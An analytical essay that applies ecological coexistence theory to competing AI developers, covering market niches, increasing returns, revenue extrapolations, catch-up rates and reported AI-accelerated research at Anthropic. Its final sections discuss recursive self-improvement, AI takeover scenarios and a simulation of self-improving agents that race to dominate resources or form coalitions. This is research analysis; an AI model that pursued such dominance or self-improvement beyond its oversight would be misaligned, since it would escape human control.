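| Difference | Stabilizing if | Not stabilizing if |
|---|---|---|
| Task specialization | Different tasks have separate budgets, and each lineage wins mainly its own | One lineage does every task well enough |
| Price tier | Some customers buy only cheap models and others only the most capable | One developer sells at both levels |
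| Open or closed weights | Some customers must run the model themselves and others need a managed service | Openness only makes a model cheaper |
| National or legal barriers | Each lineage has a market that the other cannot enter | Only one lineage has a protected market |
| Separate chip supplies | Chips are what limits growth | Customers are what limits growth |
| Second-supplier policies | Buyers spend real money on whichever lineage is rarer | The backup sits unused |

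Open weights separate open lineages from closed ones more than they separate open lineages from each other. A hospital that must run a model on its own machines cannot use a closed model, but it can choose among many open ones, which compete for its business.

National barriers help competing lineages coexist only if they run in both directions. Suppose two developers each need $10 billion a year to keep their models competitive. If neither can sell in the other's country, each one's growth uses up only its own home market, and both can persist even if their models are identical. Now suppose one country opens its market and the other does not. If the protected developer earns $8 billion at home, it needs only $2 billion from the open market, while its rival needs the full $10 billion from that market. The protected developer can therefore afford to charge lower prices there indefinitely.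 The one-sided barrier gives its lineage a fitness advantage, which could help it exclude the other.

Evidence on national niches is thin. *State of AI*, a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that Chinese open models averaged 13 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025. Only about 5 per cent of tokens were in simplified Chinese, so much of these models' use must have been in other languages. On that platform, at least, Chinese lineages were not confined to their home market. The data are weak evidence about customers inside China, who have other ways to reach Chinese models.

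A second-supplier policy protects the position of second supplier more than any particular lineage. If there are only two lineages, buyers who reserve a fifth of their spending for the smaller one guarantee it that share. If there are five, the buyers may all choose the same runner-up, and the policy then supports two lineages but not the other three.

### Lasting strengths and changing uses

Raman and colleagues tested whether developers have lasting specialities. At each date, they took every developer's highest-rated model on LM Arena and compared its ratings in eight categories. They then subtracted the developer's overall strength and the typical rating in each category, which left how much better or worse the developer did in each category than its general level would suggest.

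Of the 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 had the same sign in every quarter, over about ten quarters. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the category for English prompts. If the signs had been coin flips, only about one combination in 500 would have kept the same sign throughout, so 29 is far more than chance would produce, even allowing for models that stayed at the top of a developer's range for several quarters.

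However, a model can be relatively strong at a task without having a niche in it. Suppose a leading model is rated 1,500 in coding and 1,450 in writing, and a smaller developer's model is rated 1,300 and 1,350. The smaller developer's model is relatively strong in writing, but the leader would still win 64 per cent of writing comparisons between the two. A customer who only needs writing has no reason to consider the coding ratings, so the weaker model's relative strength does not make it more attractive to that customer.

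The specialities have also been shrinking overall, after growing at first, both among developers present throughout and in the full set. Raman and colleagues found that for each extra 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 points more there. This suggests that developers imitate rivals that lead in a category. It does not imply that every gap eventually closes, because the estimate allows each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category.

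Differences in use look much larger than differences in ability. *State of AI* reports data from OpenRouter, which automatically classified about 0.25 per cent of prompts by subject from May 2025. Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of the use of Anthropic's models, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's. Programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of the use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's models were used for a broad mix of subjects, including translation, science and law.

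We can roughly estimate niche overlap from these shares with the formula for the consumers of grass and clover. Suppose that all use falls into two equally large markets, technical work and everything else. A lineage with an 80–20 split, like Anthropic's, and one with a split of one-third to two-thirds, roughly like DeepSeek's, have an overlap of 0.65, so they could coexist if the fitness ratio were no more than about 1.5. A lineage with an even split, closer to Qwen's, would have an overlap of 0.86 with the first one, and those two could coexist only if the ratio were no more than 1.17.

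These overlaps are probably too low, because they reflect what customers chose, while the theory depends on what each lineage could take if its rival left customers unserved. Anthropic's models, for example, might be good at roleplay but cost more than most people will pay for it. The profiles also shift quickly. Science fell from more than half of the use of OpenAI's models early in 2025 to less than 15 per cent by the end of the year, when programming and technology accounted for 58 per cent.

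Demirer and colleagues found a similar division of uses in their OpenRouter data. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Translation came close to 8,000, about the value for a market split 89 to 11 between two developers. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000. The index for all uses together was clearly lower than for the individual categories, because different developers led different categories.

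One would expect that pattern if tasks were niches. But Google's models led in just over half of the 12 categories, and leaders sometimes lost their place. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, in August 2025. *State of AI* found that closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70 per cent in May 2025 to 42 per cent by the autumn. A lineage can therefore lose the market it depends on even if that market remains separate from others. Two lineages can coexist only if each keeps some market in which it can recover.

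### Differences in taste

People with the same task might also want different things from a model. Caoui (2025) examined this in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, using about 85,000 LM Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The site picks two models at random and hides their names until the user has voted, so brand loyalty and price could not influence the choice. Caoui estimated how much each feature of a model or an answer raised its chance of winning, and how much that effect varied between prompts and between people.

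Users largely agreed about ability. They differed much more about style. On Caoui's estimates, almost nobody would prefer a model with lower scores on general benchmarks, other things being equal, but about 40 per cent of users would like an answer less if it contained a table, and about 47 per cent would like it less if it contained emoji. (These percentages follow from the average and spread that he reports for each taste, for a typical prompt.)

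The value of some abilities depended on the task. Higher coding scores helped a model win on coding and mathematics prompts but made it less likely to win on at least half of the prompts for writing, casual conversation and finding information. Caoui suggests that improving a model's coding may make it somewhat less fluent. If so, no single model can be the best at everything, and task niches would last longer.

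Users' taste in style is a weaker basis for a niche, because one developer can offer several styles. OpenAI lets users adjust how warm a model sounds and how many emoji it uses, although Caoui argues that developers fix much of a model's style in training. When OpenAI released GPT-5, enough users missed the style of the older GPT-4o that the company brought it back. Both models belonged to OpenAI's lineage, so no rival benefited from this preference.

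### Can one general model take every niche?

Task niches could collapse if one model became good enough at everything. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that they collapse even before the general model is the best at each task. Most people use AI through a single interface that handles every request, so a small developer with a better model for one subject may never reach the users who would prefer it.

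Costs also favour the generalist. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion a year to develop and serves ten equally large markets, so that each market has to contribute $1 billion. A specialist that serves only one of those markets must recover all its development costs there, so it can compete only if it spends less than $1 billion a year or its customers will pay extra. Economists call the savings from spreading costs across several markets economies of scope. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies significant economies of scale and scope in foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend, and warns that these economies may concentrate the market.

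However, customers' needs also differ in ways other than the ability they require. A general model may be able to translate a manual, but a customer may want the work done for a tenth of the price or on a machine in the customer's own building. Demirer and colleagues found that the average model used for programming scored 0.51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the average for translation scored 0.32. Customers paid about $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization (helping web pages rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. If chips are scarce, a developer with a large general model will tend to use them for customers who pay more and leave some of the cheap work to other developers. Those developers would have less protection if chips became plentiful, or if the same developer sold a small model for the cheap work.

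Whether developers choose to specialize depends on what customers reward. Raman and colleagues built a model in which developers divide their investment among abilities to win as many comparisons as possible. In one example, two abilities count equally and each developer is four times as productive as the other in one of them, so each invests only in its own speciality. In another example, the developers again have very different strengths, but one ability counts for 65 per cent of the score. Both developers invest almost entirely in that ability, and their models end up with nearly identical profiles.

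### Competitors that adapt

Ecologists have studied a similar choice in species that evolve while they compete. In *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, Pastore, Barabás and colleagues (2021) simulated two species with a single trait, such as beak size. One value of the trait gives the fastest growth, but the species compete less when their values are further apart. Each species therefore evolves under pressure both to approach the best value and to move away from its rival.

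The outcome depended mainly on the breadth of the environment, or how far a species could move from the best position before its growth suffered badly. In broad environments the species tended to move apart, which reduced their overlap and could allow coexistence where it would otherwise have failed. In narrow environments they tended to converge until one excluded the other. Large changes in both overlap and fitness also usually ended in exclusion. The researchers conclude that evolution often destroys coexistence, although many people assume it promotes diversity.

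For AI developers, a broad environment would be one where many kinds of work pay almost as well as the best kind. The OpenRouter data give some reason to think the environment was narrowing. According to *State of AI*, programming grew from about 11 per cent of tokens early in 2025 to more than half late in the year, and use of OpenAI's models shifted towards it. Raman and colleagues' finding that specialities shrank is consistent with this. But total volume rose so fast that other uses grew too. A niche that loses share may still support a lineage, provided the cost of staying in business does not grow faster than the niche does.

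Adaptation also changes the test of recovery from rarity. Yamamichi and colleagues show that for evolving species the coefficients must describe both competitors after they have adapted, the resident to living almost entirely among its own kind and the invader to living almost entirely among residents. For AI, this means comparing the leader as it would be without serious rivals with the newcomer after it has redesigned its products around the leader. A newcomer might shrink under today's coefficients but grow once it had found a speciality.

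The method assumes that adaptation is fast compared with changes in abundance, but a developer that loses customers for two years may run out of money before it finds its speciality. If the rarer competitor does adapt in time, the two can take turns being more common. Yamamichi and colleagues describe models in which the declining competitor evolves to cope with its rival, recovers and becomes common, and then the rival does the same. The two coexist, although the coefficients at any one moment may predict exclusion. Alternating leadership among AI developers could have a similar cause, but each reversal would require the trailing developer to have enough money left to respond.

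### When being rare is a handicap

All the differences discussed so far lower the niche overlap or leave it unchanged. If a lineage becomes more attractive or better funded as it grows, the overlap can rise above 1. Each lineage then limits its rival more than it limits itself.

Suppose α₁₁ and α₂₂ are both 1, while α₁₂ and α₂₁ are both 1.25. The overlap is 1.25 and the fitness ratio is 1, so neither lineage is better than the other. The invasion growth rate of either one is

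r(1 − 1.25) = −0.25r

If r is 1 per year, either lineage loses half its use about every 2.8 years when rare. Neither can invade, so whichever becomes established first keeps the other out, which ecologists call a priority effect. The two could in theory stay level at about 0.44 each, but any difference would grow. If one starts at 0.46 and the other at 0.43, the first expands and the second shrinks to nothing.

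A newcomer with a fitness advantage can also fail. If the advantage is 10 per cent and the overlap is still 1.25, the newcomer's growth rate when rare is 1 − 1.25/1.1, or about −0.14 per year. It can invade only if its advantage exceeds 25 per cent, and by the same calculation, an advantage that large would let it eliminate the resident.

Increasing returns can produce these numbers. When a lineage gains a customer, that customer is no longer available to either lineage, which slows the growth of both by the same amount, say 1. But the customer's payments also fund better models. If those models restore a fifth of the growth the lineage lost, its net effect on itself is 0.8, while its effect on the rival is still 1, so the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the better models also take customers from the rival, the ratio is higher.

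### How strong are increasing returns in AI?

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes a loop that could make size an advantage. Access to compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and their payments finance the next generation of data centres. A lead grows without limit only if each round of this loop adds at least as much as the one before. If a 10 per cent lead in revenue pays for improvements that bring in another 6 per cent, which pay for improvements worth another 3.6 per cent, and so on, the lead levels off at 25 per cent.

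User data could form a second loop. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models developers that learn from their customers' feedback. Better models attract more use, which produces data that improves the models, but old data gradually loses its value. If developers learn from new data slowly compared with that loss, equal competitors can stay equal. If they learn faster than a certain threshold, a small lead in use grows until one developer takes the market, even without predatory pricing or barriers to entry. Zhang and Zhang confirm this in a simulation, but it contains the same mechanisms as their equations, so it cannot show whether real developers are above the threshold.

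In the same model, each advance by a rival also reduces the value of what a leader has already built, because customers care how an AI system compares with its rivals. A leader that stops investing loses ground quickly, so size protects a lineage in this model only while it keeps spending.

Several legal scholars and economists fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In such a market, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q. Railways are the classic case, because a second track costs nearly as much as the first. A frontier model is also expensive to train, but answering one more question with it costs little.

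Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the analogy leaves out how cheaply others can follow. Reaching a given ability first is enormously expensive, but algorithms keep improving, so matching it about six months later costs a fraction as much. They also think the loop through user data has weakened. Until late 2024, developers made progress mainly by training on more human text. Since then they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. The scarce input for this kind of training is well-designed problems.

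The argument is more convincing about data than about money, because a developer with more revenue can hire more engineers to design practice problems and buy more compute to run them. The low-cost follower persists only if enough customers will accept a six-month-old model, so its survival depends on the niche differences above or on a small fitness gap.

A better reason to doubt the loop through compute is that each increase in compute may improve models less than the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will make the abilities of models converge. If every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's avoidable errors, a model that starts with 100 such errors will have 80 after the first increase, then 64, then 51. A leader that always has ten times as much compute as this model's developer is ahead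 by 20 errors at first, then by 16, then by 13. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even a leader whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage.

Their model covers training to predict text from a fixed body of data, so it may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Customers may also pay a great deal to eliminate the last few errors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that leaders can keep widening their lead in compute only if revenue grows fast enough with scale to justify the cost. If revenue levels off, the gap in compute may shrink too. The paper calls for more research on how revenue responds to compute, which is needed to tell whether a lead will grow or level off.

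Economists who model the race to advanced AI have to assume how decisive an early lead is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the market 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Customers can still switch to a later model. With a different setting of the parameter that controls the early lead's advantage, the first developer to arrive would be almost certain to win.

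### Capacity limits, churn and entry

Chip shortages weaken the advantage of size if they stop the leader from serving more customers. In the equations, this raises the leader's effect on itself. But large developers can secure chips with long-term contracts, so a shortage protects small lineages only if they have chips of their own.

Changes of leadership are evidence against a strong priority effect. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers on the platform grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is the number of equally large developers that would produce the same concentration, so it should have fallen if size had been decisive there. The OECD also observes that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in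 model capabilities, although it expects the concentration of compute, data and skills to remain a risk.

None of this shows that a rare lineage can grow. Google and xAI already had large resources when they took the lead on OpenRouter, so neither was rare in the relevant sense. The record of new entrants is mixed. *State of AI* reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax went from no use to substantial use on the platform within a quarter. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers there nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, but most of the newcomers released open models. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December, so new lineages apparently entered mainly by releasing open models.

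Customers' habits also give established lineages some protection. *State of AI* tracked groups of users who had started using a model in the same month. In the most loyal groups, such as the people who adopted Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40 per cent were still active in the fifth month. *State of AI* suggests that these users had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their systems around it. Most later groups left sooner. But users who drop a model may move to the same developer's next model, so these figures overstate how many customers leave a lineage.

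Niche differences and increasing returns can operate at the same time, and the result depends on their relative size. In the rough calculation from usage shares, the overlap was 0.65 between the lineages that resembled Anthropic's and DeepSeek's, and 0.86 between those that resembled Anthropic's and Qwen's. Suppose growth offsets a fifth of every lineage's self-limitation, as in the example above. Both overlaps rise by a quarter, to 0.81 and 1.07, and the fitness ratios stay the same. The first pair can still coexist if its fitness ratio is below about 1.2, but the second pair cannot coexist at any fitness ratio. If the lineages in the second pair are closely matched in fitness, whichever starts larger is likely to exclude the other.

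## Whether fast-moving capability gaps overwhelm niche differences

AI models are improving so quickly that one lineage might pull away from the rest, whatever niches the others occupy. In the terms of coexistence theory, the argument for this outcome has three premises:

1. AI lineages share nearly all their limiting factors, so their niche overlap is close to 1.
2. One lineage has a large fitness advantage over the others, or a small one that keeps growing.
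3. Exclusion finishes before the lead changes hands.

If all three are true, one lineage remains. This argument applies ecological theory to AI, and nobody appears to have tested all of it on real lineages.

### Shared limits and a growing advantage

The fitter lineage excludes its rival if the niche overlap multiplied by the fitness ratio is greater than 1, so exclusion requires less overlap when the fitness ratio is larger.

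Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show some signs that it shares limits with its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. She suggests that competitors' price cuts may have put pressure on Anthropic's prices. If so, some of its customers must have been willing to switch.

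The company also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on short-term purchases of computing power. Computing power bought this way cost much more than under its multi-year contracts. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts the cost of these purchases at $5 billion. Lineages that bid for the same spare chips raise the price for each other, so this part of the chip supply is a shared limiting factor. But Anthropic is building its own infrastructure to replace the short-term purchases, which would partly separate its supply from its rivals'.

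The first premise is therefore too strong. Lineages share many limits, but customers differ in the work they need done, the price they will pay and where they can run a model.

These differences may still not be enough if the fitness advantage keeps growing. Suppose the fitness ratio starts at 1.2 and grows by 50% a year. A pair with an overlap of 0.65, roughly the figure for lineages that resemble Anthropic's and DeepSeek's, would pass the limit for coexistence after about seven months. A pair with an overlap of 0.2 would pass it after three and a half years, and a pair with an overlap of 0.05 after seven years. Only a pair with no overlap would never reach it.

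If the ratio levelled off at 4 instead, any pair with an overlap below 0.25 could coexist. The second premise therefore matters more than the first. A widening gap in test scores satisfies it only if customers keep paying for the extra ability.

### How long exclusion takes

The third premise depends on a race between exclusion and the next change of leader. If two lineages overlap completely and crowding slows both equally, as in Hardin's bank, the logarithm of their abundance ratio changes at a constant rate:

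d ln(N₁/N₂)/dt = g₁ − g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the two per-capita growth rates. A lineage that falls from half of the total to 1 per cent goes from a ratio of 1 to 1 to a ratio of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the time this takes is

4.6 ÷ (g₁ − g₂)

A difference of 0.1 per year gives 46 years, a difference of 1 gives 4.6 years, and a difference of 5 gives 11 months. These are continuous growth rates, so a lineage that doubles in a year has a rate of 0.69 and one that grows tenfold has a rate of 2.3.

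### Extrapolating from revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year before. Anthropic's logarithmic growth rate was about 2.5 per year and OpenAI's about 1.1, a difference of 1.4. If that difference persisted, the slower-growing lineage would fall from half of the two lineages' combined revenue to 1 per cent in 3.3 years.

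OpenAI had already fallen to 37 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue, so it would reach 1 per cent a little sooner, in mid-2029. But if both companies kept growing at these rates until then, OpenAI would be earning about $240 billion a quarter, 24 times as much as in 2026. Anthropic would be earning more than $23 trillion a quarter, which over a year is most of what the world economy now produces.

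The extrapolation fails for several reasons, the simplest of which is that both companies were growing. A lineage whose revenue nearly triples in a year is not being excluded, even if its share falls. The market was also expanding, and the difference between the companies' growth rates might change once they had to take customers from each other.

Caijing also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which usually means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Most of the growth apparently came from existing customers, but we can't tell from this figure how much of their new spending would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

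Anthropic's growth was also slowing. Revenue rose by about 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but by 47 per cent from the second to the third. The next table converts each figure into an annual growth rate and compares it with OpenAI's rate of 1.1, assuming that OpenAI grew evenly through the year.

| Period used for Anthropic | Anthropic's growth rate per year | Difference from OpenAI | Time to fall from half to 1 per cent |
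|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 years |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 years |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 10 years |

Adding one more quarter of data changes the answer from two years to ten. Monthly data might even reverse it. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from news reports that Anthropic's revenue barely grew between July and September. If OpenAI was still growing at its average rate, it was growing faster than Anthropic by then.

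Differences in accounting matter less here. If Anthropic's figure includes the fees that cloud companies keep on marketplace sales, and those fees were the same proportion of revenue as in 2025, removing them would lower the figure from $17 billion to about $15.7 billion. This would delay the projected date by only about three weeks, because the method depends mainly on growth rates. The fees would matter more if the marketplace share of sales had changed a lot during the year, because the growth rate would then be wrong.

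A longer record gives a similar difference between the companies. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, a difference in log growth rate of about 1 per year. It also reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The total can speed up even if no company does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Faster growth in industry revenue is therefore not evidence that the leader's advantage is growing.

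Even a steady fall in a competitor's share could end in either exclusion or coexistence at unequal sizes. In the earlier worked example, with an overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 1.5, two competitors that started with equal shares would settle at 9 to 1. Someone who watched the weaker one fall from 50 to 15 per cent might predict its extinction, but its share would level off at 10 per cent.

### When the lead changes hands

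Suppose one lineage's per-capita growth rate exceeds its rival's by 2 per year, but the advantage switches between them every six months. If they start with equal shares, the first lineage's share rises to 73 per cent in the first six months and falls back to 50 per cent in the next six. This cycle repeats as long as the advantage alternates evenly. Without the reversals, the slower lineage's share would fall to 1 per cent after 2.3 years.

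Alternating leads are an equalizing mechanism because they reduce the average fitness difference to zero, but they don't stabilize coexistence by themselves. If the first lineage's lead lasts a year instead of six months, its share reaches 88 per cent. When the regular six-month turns resume, its share swings between 73 and 88 per cent, and no mechanism returns it to the old range.

Real leads are unlikely to be so regular. If a coin flip decided which lineage led in each six-month period, one would fall below 1 per cent after about 12 years on average. One lineage would still be lost, but this would take about five times as long as under a permanent lead.

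Contracts could change this result through the storage effect. Suppose a fifth of customers choose a new supplier every six months and the rest keep theirs. Each lineage gets new sign-ups in proportion to its size multiplied by its current attractiveness, and whichever lineage leads is four times as attractive as the other.

When a rare lineage is ahead, it keeps 80 per cent of its customers and gains four new ones for each one it loses, so it grows to 1.6 times its size. When it is behind, it keeps the same share but gains only one new customer for every four it loses, so it shrinks to 0.85 times its size. After one period of each, it is 36 per cent larger. If every customer chose again every six months, the rare lineage would quadruple when ahead and shrink to a quarter when behind, ending where it started. Partial loyalty limits the losses in bad periods more than it limits the gains in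 good ones, so alternating leads stabilize coexistence in this example.

This protection has two requirements that AI lineages may not meet. First, the rare lineage must have enough chips to serve its new customers in its good periods. Moonshot did not have enough after it released Kimi K3. Second, the rare lineage must also have periods in the lead. After two and a half years behind, the lineage in the example would have lost more than half of its customers.

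### Catching up

Whether a trailing developer gets its turn depends partly on how fast it can catch up. Raman and colleagues' earlier finding that developers improve more where they trail corresponds to a catch-up coefficient of 0.48, meaning that a developer closes 48 per cent of any extra gap with each release. The standard error was about 0.12, so the coefficient could plausibly lie between about 0.25 and 0.7. It was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to analyse.

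Random error in the ratings could produce a false catch-up effect. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its developer appears both to trail further and to improve more with the next model. When Raman and colleagues corrected for this, the coefficient fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also got positive estimates when they compared developers with the second-best rival or the average of the top three, and when they split the releases in half. The effect was largest among developers whose models were weak overall.

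With a coefficient of this size, each release would remove 48 per cent of the gap between the leader and the follower in a simplified case where the two otherwise improved equally. A gap of 200 points would fall to 104, then 54, then 28.

But catch-up of this kind only limits the gap if the leader keeps improving faster. Suppose the leader gains 50 points more per release than the follower would gain without catching up. The gap then settles at 50/0.48, or about 104 points, where catching up exactly offsets the leader's extra progress. If the leader's extra gain doubles to 100 points, the gap settles at about 208, and the leader's expected share of wins rises from 65 to 77 per cent.

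In the same paper's model of how developers invest, every gap shrinks towards zero under two conditions. Each extra unit of investment must eventually add almost nothing to ability, and developers must direct enough of their improvement towards the areas where they trail.

Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of total past investment, and one developer has invested $100 billion and another $50 billion. If each invests another $100 billion, the gap in ability shrinks to 42 per cent of its original size. After ten rounds of this, it is down to 7 per cent. But if the leader invests enough to keep its total at twice the follower's, the gap stays the same. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in ability can persist if developers' total investments diverge.

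The model cannot show exclusion, because it has a fixed number of developers and losing comparisons never forces any of them to stop. In the AI market, a developer whose models fall behind may lose the revenue or investment it needs to catch up. The estimate from real data has a similar limit, because it covers only developers with at least four changes of leading model and so omits those that gave up early.

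### A leader that speeds up

The best evidence that a leading developer is speeding up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

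Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

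When a leading developer speeds up, the effect on rivals depends on whether they speed up too. If a follower is four months behind and both developers double their pace, the follower stays four months behind, but the gap in ability doubles because each month now brings twice as much progress. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year the follower would need 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader had reached by then.

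METR studied only Anthropic, so its results do not show which of these is happening. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues from the public index that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and took the lead. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled and they caught up.

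On this interpretation, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could have accelerated OpenAI first and Anthropic later. Nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to AI assistance, because AI agents were not good enough then. The lead would alternate between developers, and a third could take it next.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would follow if the acceleration compounded, with each better model speeding up work on the next. A naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

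These explanations are partly compatible, since METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. But they have different consequences for coexistence. Rivals can adopt a new training method if that caused the acceleration, but if the leader's own models caused it, rivals need assistants of similar quality, which the leader can withhold by keeping its best models for internal use.

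METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the report's main conclusions to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could still copy part of its advantage if they knew how it worked.

The second premise therefore has some support for capability but much less for fitness. Anthropic, a leading developer, has sped up, but public model ratings have moved closer together, and nobody has shown that the acceleration gives it a growing advantage in revenue after costs.

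### Diverging capability is not exclusion

In the self-published post *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, Langley, who writes as ninjahawk, uses a model to argue that one intelligence will inevitably dominate in the long run whenever agents can improve themselves, even if they occupy separate niches.

Capability in the model, S, grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

If β is zero, growth is exponential. If β is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If β is negative, growth is faster than exponential and capability becomes infinite in finite time. The model assumes that β turns negative once an agent passes a certain capability level. More capable agents also get a larger share of common resources, which helps them grow faster still.

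Langley varied how much of their resources the agents shared and compared their capabilities at a fixed time.

| Share of resources in common | Average ratio of capabilities |
|---|---|
| 100% | 265,477 |
| 50% | 85,290 |
| 20% | 15,357 |
| 10% | 3,612 |
| None | 1,103 |

The ratio is still enormous when the agents share no resources, and Langley concludes from this that separate niches do not prevent a singleton. But the weaker agent in the last row has not been excluded in the ecological sense, because it keeps all its resources and goes on growing. Similarly, if rabbit populations on two separate islands grow at different rates, the ratio between them can rise without limit while both thrive. A diverging ratio leads to exclusion only if the leader can take the resources the other depends on.

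The ratio also exaggerates how far behind the weaker agent is. If two agents with separate resources follow the same growth equation, the follower reaches each capability level a fixed time after the leader. With β = −0.3 and starting capabilities of 1.1 and 1, the leader's capability becomes infinite at about time 3.24 and the follower's at about time 3.33.

| Time | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
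|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 3.00 | 3 |
| 3.20 | 58 |
| 3.23 | About 3,000 |

The follower is 0.094 time units behind the leader in every row, or 34 days if a time unit is a year. The ratio grows so large because the leader is about to reach infinity, and the follower would reach it 34 days later.

The result therefore depends heavily on faster-than-exponential growth. In one of Langley's comparisons, the ratio at a given time was about 19 million when one agent had passed the threshold, but 1.55 without a threshold. Langley's May 2026 paper corrects some of the post's stronger claims. His data do not support the premise that capability grows faster than exponentially.

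A ratio of that size would still matter to the balance of power, because the weaker lineage could hardly restrain the stronger one. The stronger lineage might also eventually use its capability to enter the weaker one's niche, and their resources would then no longer be separate.

### Head starts and coalitions

The case for a future with many AIs starts from how short the leader's head start is likely to be. If two lineages follow the same exponential path, the leader's advantage is

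2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

A lineage with a four-month head start is 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, 16 times if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times if it doubles every week. The early literature on AI takeover often described scenarios in which an AI improves itself within hours or days, which would make even a short head start decisive.

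Cycles may be slower because, even if an AI system thinks of an improvement quickly, someone has to train the next model, and building data centres and power supplies takes months or years. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer four months ahead can train about one before its nearest rival reaches the same stage. Cycles could be much faster for improvements that do not need a new model, such as better software around an existing one.

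Diminishing returns would narrow the gap further, because the leader would slow down first. This is uncertain, however. Past AI progress relied on rapidly growing inputs of money, staff and chips, so it gives little direct evidence about what a self-improving system could do with fixed inputs. METR also did not find strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, which counts against the argument from diminishing returns.

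If a small head start compounds, the trailing lineages could form a coalition against the leader. Players of strategy games often do this when one of them threatens to win, because they expect the leader to defeat them one by one otherwise. A leader that could beat any single rival may be unable to beat several together. If the coalition always opposed whichever lineage was largest, it would also be a stabilizing mechanism in the ecological sense, because it would limit a lineage more as it grew.

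The coalitions Langley tested in his model failed. In one trial, eight agents pooled their resources against a single rival and got 88 per cent of the total, but each member had only about 11 per cent while the rival had 12, so the rival passed the threshold first. In other trials, all the weaker agents joined against whoever was leading. They held back the first leader, but one of them then took the lead, and some agent always reached a tenfold lead eventually.

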